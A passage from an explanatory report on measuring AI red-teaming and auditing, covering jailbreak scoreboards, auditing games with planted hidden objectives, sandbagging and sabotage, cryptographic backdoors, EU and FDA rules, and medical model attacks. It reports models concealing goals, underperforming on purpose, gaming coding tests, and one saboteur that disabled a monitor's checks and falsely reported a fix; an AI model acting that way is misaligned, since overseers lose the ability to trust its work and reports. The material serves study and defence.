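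Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten requests in the political category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one request would clearly have broken the policy, answering seven arguably would have, and answering the other two clearly would not have. Many of the requests began with "Can you" and gave no details of a campaign, so they could reasonably be read as questions about the model's abilities. When asked whether it could write policy proposals for a candidate, Llama 3 replied by asking for more information. It refused the one request whose answer would clearly have broken the policy.

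Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks involving political activities, which OpenAI bans, succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest rate of any category. Only one of the ten requests clearly violated the ban, so that rate is poor evidence that the models broke it. Comparisons between categories are also weak because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A model may seem worse at refusing one kind of harm only because the testers wrote milder requests about it.

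### Three current scoreboards

Three organisations publish scores that readers might use to choose between current models, but their main scores estimate different quantities. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many kinds of risk, including help with chemical and biological weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind FAR.AI's cost figures. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with the article *Toward a safer future*.

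| Scoreboard | What the score estimates | Better scores are |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, chemical and biological misuse | The chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt | Lower |
| Timm and colleagues | The cost of finding one jailbreak that works on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in a subject | Higher |
| Artificial Analysis | An average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals | Higher |

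In early December 2026, Gray Swan gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 1.4 per cent for chemical misuse and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 per cent. These are single-attempt rates, so they do not show what a persistent attacker would achieve. With 50 independent attempts at every goal, the success rate would rise to 51 per cent for Astra and 95 per cent for Neon if all goals were equally hard. The rates would stay at 1.4 and 5.7 per cent if attempts at a few goals always succeeded and attempts at the rest always failed. Since the two ranges overlap, the scores don't show which model would hold up better against 50 attempts.

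Gray Swan keeps its test requests private to keep them out of training data. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise train a model to refuse exactly those requests. But it also means outsiders can't check the requests one by one, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with the political category.

The company also runs public contests, which supply attacks for its tests. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded, and 1,179 participants (26 per cent) broke at least one model. Neither percentage is comparable with the 1.4 per cent for Astra, because that figure comes from a fixed test, whereas the contestants chose their own attacks.

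FAR.AI's scoreboard takes persistence into account by pricing the whole search. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries candidate jailbreaks one at a time, testing each on eight requests and giving those that pass a full test on 103. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and one candidate in ten passes the short test. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average. If one candidate in 50 works reliably, the expected cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44. The full formula gives a higher figure if the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because an attacker is then less likely to find one early.

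The result depends heavily on the definition of cost. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity costs $24 on average, which is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also gives $206 for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and uses the short test, and $954 for one who skips the short test and tests every candidate in full. The models rank in the same order under all the definitions, so the ranking is more dependable than any particular price.

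The attacker's skill matters too. For Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled candidates worked reliably in at least one subject, compared with 385 of 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. The published costs are for the random search, run with FAR.AI's own software. They leave out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 answers that people had labelled, which allows a rough test of the judge-error formula. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the acceptable answers and missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. If those rates applied to a jailbreak that truly worked on 90 per cent of requests, its average score would be

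0.764 × 0.90 + 0.023 × 0.10 ≈ 0.69,

which is below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. The scoreboard may therefore miss some very effective jailbreaks, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. The judge may miss fewer answers from strong jailbreaks than this assumes, because the labelled sample deliberately included many attempts that it had marked as failures.

They argue that these errors do not affect the comparison between models because the error rates were similar. They could compare miss rates only for the two weaker models, at 24.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0 per cent for Grok 4.3, because the samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks for the judge to miss. Annotators first labelled five GPT-5.5 answers as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had passed over, but reversed all five labels in a blind review. Finding no real jailbreaks among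 100 randomly chosen answers from each of these two models puts their true rates in those trials below about 3 per cent, by the rule of three. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between the stronger and weaker models, although most of the labelled answers came from earlier versions than those on the scoreboard.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the tests, have the same lower limit of about $14,000 in every subject, so this limit cannot show which model is harder to break. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same limit in biology, where the random search also found nothing.

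Money is also a better measure for some attackers than for others. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, which deals with AI-assisted hacking, recommends expected cost per success when an attacker can fail and try again. It suits a spy attacking one specific live system less well, because a single failed attempt can alert the defenders. Someone looking for a jailbreak may be in a similar position if the company bans accounts after a few suspicious requests. FAR.AI's formula does not account for getting caught.

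The Safety Index is the only one of these scores that also penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis averages five tests to produce it, one of which checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests under common attacks. Models that behave very differently can get the same average. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals of harmful requests count twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and answers 90 per cent of harmless ones then scores 90, as does a model that refuses 99 per cent and answers 72 per cent. The first model answers ten times as many harmful requests, while the second refuses nearly three times as many harmless ones.

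Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself, without the separate safety filters that a company might add. This is meant to imitate a motivated attacker, who could download an open model and run it without filters. The approach is reasonable for assessing misuse, but less helpful to a firm choosing a model for customer service, because the firm could add filters to an open model and the index does not measure that combination. The index also leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, because the right response there often depends on judgement or context. A high score therefore does not show that a model treats loan applicants fairly or protects their data.

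### Findings that need no rate

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red-teaming that produces rates for comparison. Red-teamers also try to prove that a failure can happen, or to find kinds of failure nobody had thought of, and neither requires a rate. Microsoft's testers did not have to know how often their malicious video file would work before the developers replaced the outdated software. If the bank's assistant reveals one real payslip to a stranger, the bank knows that the assistant can leak payslips, whether the red team needed two attempts or 2,000.

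## A model with a planted flaw: testing the testers

A red team can prove that the bank's assistant leaks payslips, but it cannot tell the bank what share of the assistant's flaws it has found. Calculating that share requires the total number of flaws, which people normally know only if they planted them. Software testers have long planted faults to check how thorough their testing is, and AI researchers now do the same with language models. In the best-known case, three of four teams worked out a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Results in later tests varied widely with the flaw, how the researchers had planted it and the investigators' tools.

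### Seeded faults and overlapping searches

Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which testers insert 100 faults into a program. After some time they have found 73 of these, along with 219 real faults. If the inserted faults are as easy to find as the real ones, the testers have also found 73 per cent of the real faults. The program therefore started with about

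219 ÷ 0.73 = 300

real faults, and 81 remain.

*Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) showed how to calculate confidence limits for such estimates. The limits allow for chance, but not for the possibility that the inserted faults were easier to find than the real ones. If the testers had found only half of the real faults, the total would be 438.

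Testers can also estimate the total without planting anything, by applying capture–recapture to the overlap between two searches. In the earlier example, teams that found 20 and 15 flaws had 5 in common, which suggested a total of 60. With 10 in common, the estimate would be

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a common variant, Chapman's formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives 21 × 16 ÷ 11 − 1, or about 29.5 flaws in total.

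The estimate holds only if the system stays the same between the searches, the teams work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find. Teams that share methods are not independent, and flaws that their methods cannot reveal are harder to find than the rest. Suppose the system has 60 flaws, but both teams use the same tools, which can reveal only 30 of them. If the teams find 20 and 15 flaws, they will have about 10 in common by chance, and the estimate will again be 30. Together they will have found about 25 flaws, which they will think is 83 per cent of the total when it is 42 per cent. Two red teams that both tested the loan system only through the assistant's chat box could make this mistake.

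Researchers have used overlap estimates for software inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). The results are mixed. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that the estimates are too low because software does not fully meet the method's assumptions. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns of extreme overestimates and underestimates, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) recommends at least four inspectors.

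*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate models that allow some bugs to be harder to find or some testers to be more skilled. But no model can reliably count flaws that every team's methods would miss. Briand and colleagues had to plant defects to check how accurate overlap estimates were. They put between 15 and 29 into each of four documents before professionals inspected them. These were real mistakes that people had made when writing the documents or had found later in development, so they were more realistic than invented ones.

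### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a flaw in a variant of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 and had four teams look for it. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the model had one hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The motivation was to please the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. An investigator could therefore notice several habits without discovering what connected them.

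The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) credit them with inspiring a method of planting a behaviour by training a model on documents that describe the behaviour, instead of on examples of the model doing it.

The teams did not know what the researchers had planted, and three of the four identified it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful teams examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, among other techniques. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features, which people can interpret by looking at the text that activates them. Using the tool requires access to the model's internals.

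Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the model's internals. An investigator gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may reveal its planted flaw this way, even though it has learned to hide it when answering as an assistant.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging but gives an imprecise estimate of the success rate. If the teams were a random sample of similar teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 19 to 99 per cent. All four investigated the same model, so the result covers a single flaw. The game included no harmless models made to look suspicious, so it was a poor test of how often investigators raise false alarms.

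Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can repeat it without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time. Agents often fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. These figures may overstate how well the agents would do on other models, because Anthropic had also used this challenge to develop them.

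The agents' wins depended on tools for reading the model's internals and on a search of its training data. This is good evidence that such access can help, but the game may have made it more useful than it would usually be. If the training data include documents describing the planted behaviour, a search can lead almost directly to the answer. The data would probably not describe a flaw that developers had introduced by accident.

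### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four versions of the same model, for a total of 56 models. Each version combined one of two ways of planting the behaviour, descriptive documents or example conversations, with one of two ways of training the model not to confess.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of every run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This scoring rule is generous, since a company would have to check all ten. The table gives success rates across all the models for ordinary chat and five additional tools.

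| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that got the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

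None of the three best tools needed access to the model's internal activity. Much of their success came from the helper, a second language model that produced many different prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat. The agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

Averages across all 14 behaviours hide large differences between them.

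| Planted behaviour | Ordinary chat | With an additional tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information if a user might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 with red-teaming summaries |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with red-teaming summaries |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation (one version) | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, 15 of 16 with texts to continue |
| Gives Anthropic's researchers only praise (two versions) | Rarely found | 29 of 32 with users' messages |

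The red-teaming summaries more than doubled the success rate for one behaviour and greatly reduced it for another. Agents given the summaries tended to follow up suspicions from them instead of exploring for themselves. The last behaviour is hard to find by chatting, because the agent has to think of claiming to work at Anthropic. When the model wrote users' messages, some of the users it invented made that claim, which gave the agent the idea.

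How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2 per cent of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

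### What internal access adds

For the easiest models in AuditBench, five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Even when a tool produced a good clue, the agent often failed to use it. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code designed only to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about programming competitions, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

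So access to a model's weights does not help much unless the investigator has a good way to use it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) seems to provide one, an add-on that researchers train to make a model report behaviours it has learned. Investigators did better on AuditBench with this add-on than with any other method tested, whether or not the other method needed internal access.

*Computation, not weight access* (2026) examines the same question for networks that predict patients' medical risks. Language models had to find groups of patients whose predicted risk was inconsistent with their other characteristics. Some received the network's weights without tools, some the weights and a calculator, and some a calculator and only the network's predictions. The ability to run calculations mattered more than seeing the weights. These networks differ from a language model with a secret, but the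 comparison separates the effect of weight access from that of computation, which outside auditors often request together.

### Tests with innocent models

The AuditBench agent started with the information that every model had something to find. Real auditors don't have this information, and a false alarm could delay a harmless product. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore used two models that sandbagged and three that did not. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for example by giving wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly.

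A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to sort them. They classified one of the five correctly, which is worse than the two or three expected from tossing a coin. They flagged all three innocent models and one of the two sandbaggers, for a precision of 25 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent. Cedar was the sandbagger they missed, and they wrote that it was "the only model that should be deployed".

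The team had relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. It could also examine the models' internal activity with probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception. The probes would have improved the team's predictions somewhat, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the team realised that it had been sandbagging. This brought the team's correct classifications to two out of five. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the task where the other sandbagger was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would probably have worked there, but training also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, so a rise in scores did not prove sandbagging.

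An auditor at Anthropic did much better on an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that did not sabotage it. When someone asked one saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed. An automated red-teamer produced about 2,100 conversations with simulated users and tools. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

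The automated reports alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the program had marked individual conversations as suspicious, but averaging the scores and summarising thousands of conversations hid this evidence, so a person had to go back and read the worst ones.

Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide, whereas Taylor and colleagues had set out to fool the investigators. This probably explains much of the gap between five correct answers and one. The tests also involved different people, models and tools, and each used a single team or auditor, so neither gives a general detection rate.

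### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A high detection rate for planted flaws is reassuring only if natural flaws are about as easy to find, and there is some evidence that planted ones are easier. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of numbers a short program would produce. The program used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

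Karvonen and colleagues then asked AI agents to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They gave some of the agents one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws. None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers think a planted flaw often shows up as a topic unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, and the tools seldom revealed which part it was.

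This is a serious warning, but Karvonen and colleagues showed the agents a behaviour and asked what caused it, whereas an auditor first has to discover the behaviour. A tool that explains known mistakes poorly could still help find unknown ones.

Szablewski and colleagues compared planted flaws more directly. They trained harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small models by several methods, and adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. One tool answers questions about a model's internal activity in ordinary language. An AI investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16.3 per cent of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Quirks that the researchers mixed into a model's normal training, which is more realistic, were often among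 the hardest to find.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than those that do so by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues, like Szablewski and colleagues, recommend planting flaws in many ways, since nobody knows which best imitates a natural one. This would show how much the detection rate varies with the method, but natural flaws could still fall outside that range.

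Because human teams are scarce, Anthropic uses automated investigators, which can start afresh as often as needed. Repeated runs show precisely how often the agents find a flaw, but people may not find it at the same rate. Anthropic says its agents sometimes fail in ways that a person would not, for instance by losing track of a long investigation. Extra runs also don't increase the number of flaws tested, and AuditBench has thousands of runs but only 14 planted behaviours.

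Planted flaws are still useful as a minimum test. If a team misses a simple one, its failure to find anything in a real product is weak evidence that the product is sound.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some planted flaws are impossible to find in practice, however good the investigators are. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for certain backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that change a model's answer when someone alters the input in a secret way. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making a small change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

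One version of the proof covers only investigators who can submit applications but cannot examine the classifier's code or weights. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The firm can add a backdoor to any classifier, which then behaves normally unless an application contains a valid signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that the original and altered classifiers treat differently. Seeing some of the firm's altered applications would not help the bank create new ones. This version assumes that the signatures are secure.

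Another version of the result holds even if the bank has the weights and all the training data. The firm uses the agreed training method on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs at the start. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proof depends on the widely held but unproven assumption that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, such as some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

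The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from investigators with full access covers only two simple training methods, one for random Fourier features and one for a type of network with one hidden layer. It does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model trained in the usual way. It also does not apply to ordinary flaws, which nobody has protected with cryptography.

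The bank may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. It could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the firm used them correctly, although this takes extra computation and does not work well if the bank also depends on the firm's expertise. It could add random noise to each application before the model scores it, which would mask small secret changes. But it would need to know roughly how large those changes could be, and too much noise would make the classifier useless. A little extra training is less reliable, because the signature backdoors can survive it.

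Attackers who can only poison the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who teach a model a secret rule only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn the rule this way, so can a defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a bank that has never seen one would have nothing to learn from.

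## A medical device under the EU AI Act: what assessors of high-risk systems must show

Developers mostly decide how thoroughly to test their AI systems, but in the EU the manufacturers of many medical devices will soon have to satisfy an outside assessor. The EU AI Act requires protection against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, but it does not require these manufacturers to use threat modelling or red-teaming. Either method can supply some of the evidence for the assessor, although a diagnostic device also has serious risks that neither would reveal.

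Suppose a manufacturer develops software that reads chest X-rays. A learned component scores each image for signs of lung cancer. A language model then drafts a report from the score, the patient's referral letter and the hospital's treatment guidelines, and a radiologist corrects and signs it.

### How the device becomes high-risk

The Act treats some systems as high-risk because of their use. One listed use is assessing people's creditworthiness, so the loan bank's screening model would be high-risk. The X-ray software is high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU's medical device regulation, which requires an outside assessment of most diagnostic software.

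An AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, narrowed this category. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that distributes X-rays evenly among radiologists might therefore fall outside the category, but not if a malfunction could leave urgent scans unread. The change does not help the manufacturer of the X-ray software, because that software is itself the medical device, not a component of one.

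The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. It examines the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment, so the manufacturer needs to go through only one procedure.

### What Articles 9, 15 and 55 require

Under Article 9, the manufacturer must manage risks throughout the device's life. It must identify and address known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set in advance. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must update its risk analysis with what it learns.

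Such thresholds work better for accuracy than for resistance to attack. The manufacturer could require the software to detect at least 90 per cent of the cancers in a set of 2,000 X-rays. A limit on successful attacks would mean little unless the manufacturer also specified the attackers' skill, budget and number of attempts.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The manufacturer must state the device's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the device must withstand errors and outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, it must also have protections against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained models used in training, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

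Neither article mentions threat modelling or red-teaming, and the 2026 amendments left both articles unchanged. A threat model would still be a natural way to document the search for foreseeable risks, and resistance to adversarial examples would be hard to show without attacking the software.

The Act is more specific about general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their developers to conduct and document adversarial testing, and an annex gives red-teaming as an example. The language model in the X-ray software may well be one of these models, but its developer will have tested it for systemic risks, not for mistakes in radiology reports.

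The device manufacturer therefore has to do its own tests, and it may need the developer's help to do them. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer will provide.

The 2026 amendments mention red-teaming in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duties of its own. Under that recital, a new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies.

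### Later dates and missing standards

The duties for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this date covers most AI-enabled medical devices. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027.

A manufacturer that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until it significantly changes the design. Hospitals could therefore be buying X-ray software in 2030 that nobody has assessed under Article 15.

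The main reason for the delay was a lack of standards. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The manufacturer must protect the software against adversarial examples, but no harmonised standard yet specifies which attacks to try or what result would be good enough.

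The requirements may also change. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers can skip the overlapping parts of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further and amend the list of product laws through which devices become high-risk. The list has two parts. The 2026 law moved machinery to the second, and medical devices could be moved there too. Articles 9 and 15 do not apply directly to the second part, so equivalent rules for machinery have to be written into machinery law.

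### Threat modelling in US device submissions

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued in February 2026, explicitly recommends that manufacturers model threats throughout the design process and include the documentation when they apply to sell a device. The guidance isn't binding. US law does require makers of "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet, to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure, but they may do so without following the guidance.

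The FDA lets manufacturers choose their threat-modelling method, but they should explain their choice. STRIDE would be acceptable. Whichever method they use, the threat model should cover the whole system around the device, including hospital networks and update servers. It should also include risks that arise in the supply chain, during maintenance and when a hospital disposes of the device.

Manufacturers should also state their assumptions. The FDA suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay anything sent over it. Most assumptions in the threat models that Van Landuyt and Joosen studied served to exclude threats, whereas this one adds them. An analyst of the X-ray software who adopted it could not dismiss altered images on the grounds that only hospital staff can use the network.

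Under the guidance, manufacturers should also show that their safeguards work against the threats in their threat models, and submit penetration test reports. Each report should describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the findings. If outsiders did the testing, the FDA wants their original report, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave out unfavourable results.

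None of this guarantees a complete threat model. A team that missed two thirds of the threats, as the students did on the publishing system, could still submit a document with every recommended heading. The FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past incidents or models, so it advises manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. Manufacturers in the EU will have the same difficulty if they try to set probabilistic thresholds for attacks under Article 9.

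### Clinicians as red-teamers

Red-teaming in medicine has mostly meant looking for bad answers, whether or not anyone would want to cause them. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming event at which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical situations. The researchers collected one answer to each prompt from each of four versions of ChatGPT, the last of which came out after the event. Six medically trained reviewers rechecked the answers.

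Of the 1,504 answers, 303 (20.1 per cent) were inappropriate. About half of these contained factual errors and a third contained bias. GPT-3.5 gave a due date of 30 November for a patient whose last period began on 1 September, although its stated method of adding 280 days gives a date in early June. GPT-4 drafted a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, although according to the prompt the doctor would leave the letter in the lobby of the patient's workplace.

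The most error-prone tasks were not the most dangerous. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of all answers that could harm a patient who followed them.

| Task | Answers | Inappropriate | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plans | 448 | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Lists of possible diagnoses | 176 | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Messages to patients | 280 | 20.7% | 3.2% |
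| Summaries | 172 | 22.7% | 4.7% |
| Fact-checking | 280 | 23.9% | 1.8% |

Treatment plans had the fewest inappropriate answers and the most potentially harmful ones. A manufacturer that reported only the overall rate would hide this.

For 81 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer but at least one newer version did not. Chance may explain some of these cases, because each version answered only once. The results are still a good reason to repeat the tests whenever a supplier updates the language model inside a device. The models are long out of date, and the 20.1 per cent figure does not estimate how often they failed in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to find failures.

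Clinicians can also miss what an answer leaves out. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes NOHARM, a benchmark in which experts annotated advice from 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Up to 24.6 per cent of cases had the potential for severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. A red-teamer can easily recognise a dangerous dose in a draft report, but must know the right treatment to notice that a recommendation for an urgent scan is missing.

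### Automated attacks on medical models

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent study, used programs as attackers to test 15 language models for robustness, privacy, bias and invented facts. The robustness test began with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. The median model answered 86 per cent correctly, and 80 per cent when told that more than one option could be right.

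They then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. An attacking program had up to five rounds to make the model change its answer, using six predefined techniques such as adding a distracting story, a misleading hint or a physiologically impossible detail. The median failure rate was 94 per cent. The most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69 per cent.

Pan and colleagues repeated the test with 192 open-ended cases that doctors had written scoring criteria for. The best model scored 42 per cent before any attack. When the program tried to make the six best models violate criteria they had initially met, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time on average.

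These figures are alarming, but they measure how often a model failed at least once in five rounds of attack, not how often a patient would receive bad advice. The attacker adapted to each reply and needed only one success. If the rounds were independent, even a 43 per cent chance of failure in each would give an overall failure rate of about 94 per cent. Some of the original correct answers may also have been lucky guesses that the model would not have repeated even without an attack. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

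The results for privacy and bias are less clear because the paper gives two sets of figures. Its summary reports privacy leaks in 86 per cent of scenarios and changed recommendations in 81 per cent of bias tests, while its results section gives averages above 90 per cent for privacy and 85 per cent for bias. The rate of invented facts was above 74 per cent, but that test used fixed prompts and an automated detector, so it was closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming.

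Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence that exam scores do little to predict how a model behaves under pressure. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports a similar result. The two models that were best at diagnosis and analysing records were, like all the others tested, substantially vulnerable to researchers' attempts to make them produce medical disinformation.

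### Sorting the device's risks by method

The X-ray software has risks that call for different kinds of evidence.

| Risk | Most useful method |
|---|---|
| Someone alters stored X-rays or treatment guidelines | STRIDE |
| Someone signs a false report with a stolen log-in | STRIDE |
| An attack on the network stops the hospital from reading scans | STRIDE |
| Small changes to an X-ray hide a tumour from the model | Red-teaming |
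| Hidden text in a referral letter changes the draft report | Red-teaming |
| The language model adds a finding that is not in the X-ray | Red-teaming |
| The software misses more cancers in some groups of patients | Subgroup analysis |
| Accuracy falls after the hospital buys new scanners | Monitoring after sale |
| Radiologists accept wrong results | Reader study |

The altered guidelines show how STRIDE and red-teaming can work together. An analyst using STRIDE would ask who can change the guideline store, but could not tell from the diagram whether the language model would notice a change. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 21 models. In each of 500 clinical cases, a model chose between a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful alteration. The models chose the altered copy 40.6 per cent of the time, compared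 with 50 per cent for guessing. On the most dangerous changes, such as removed warnings and wrong doses, they failed between 54.2 and 61.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A manufacturer with these results would know that it has to protect the guideline store itself, because it cannot count on the model to spot tampering.

#### Worse accuracy for some patients

STRIDE is about attackers, but the software can work badly on some patients without being attacked. A red team could find a missed cancer in any group of patients, but one example would not show that the software misses cancers more often in that group.

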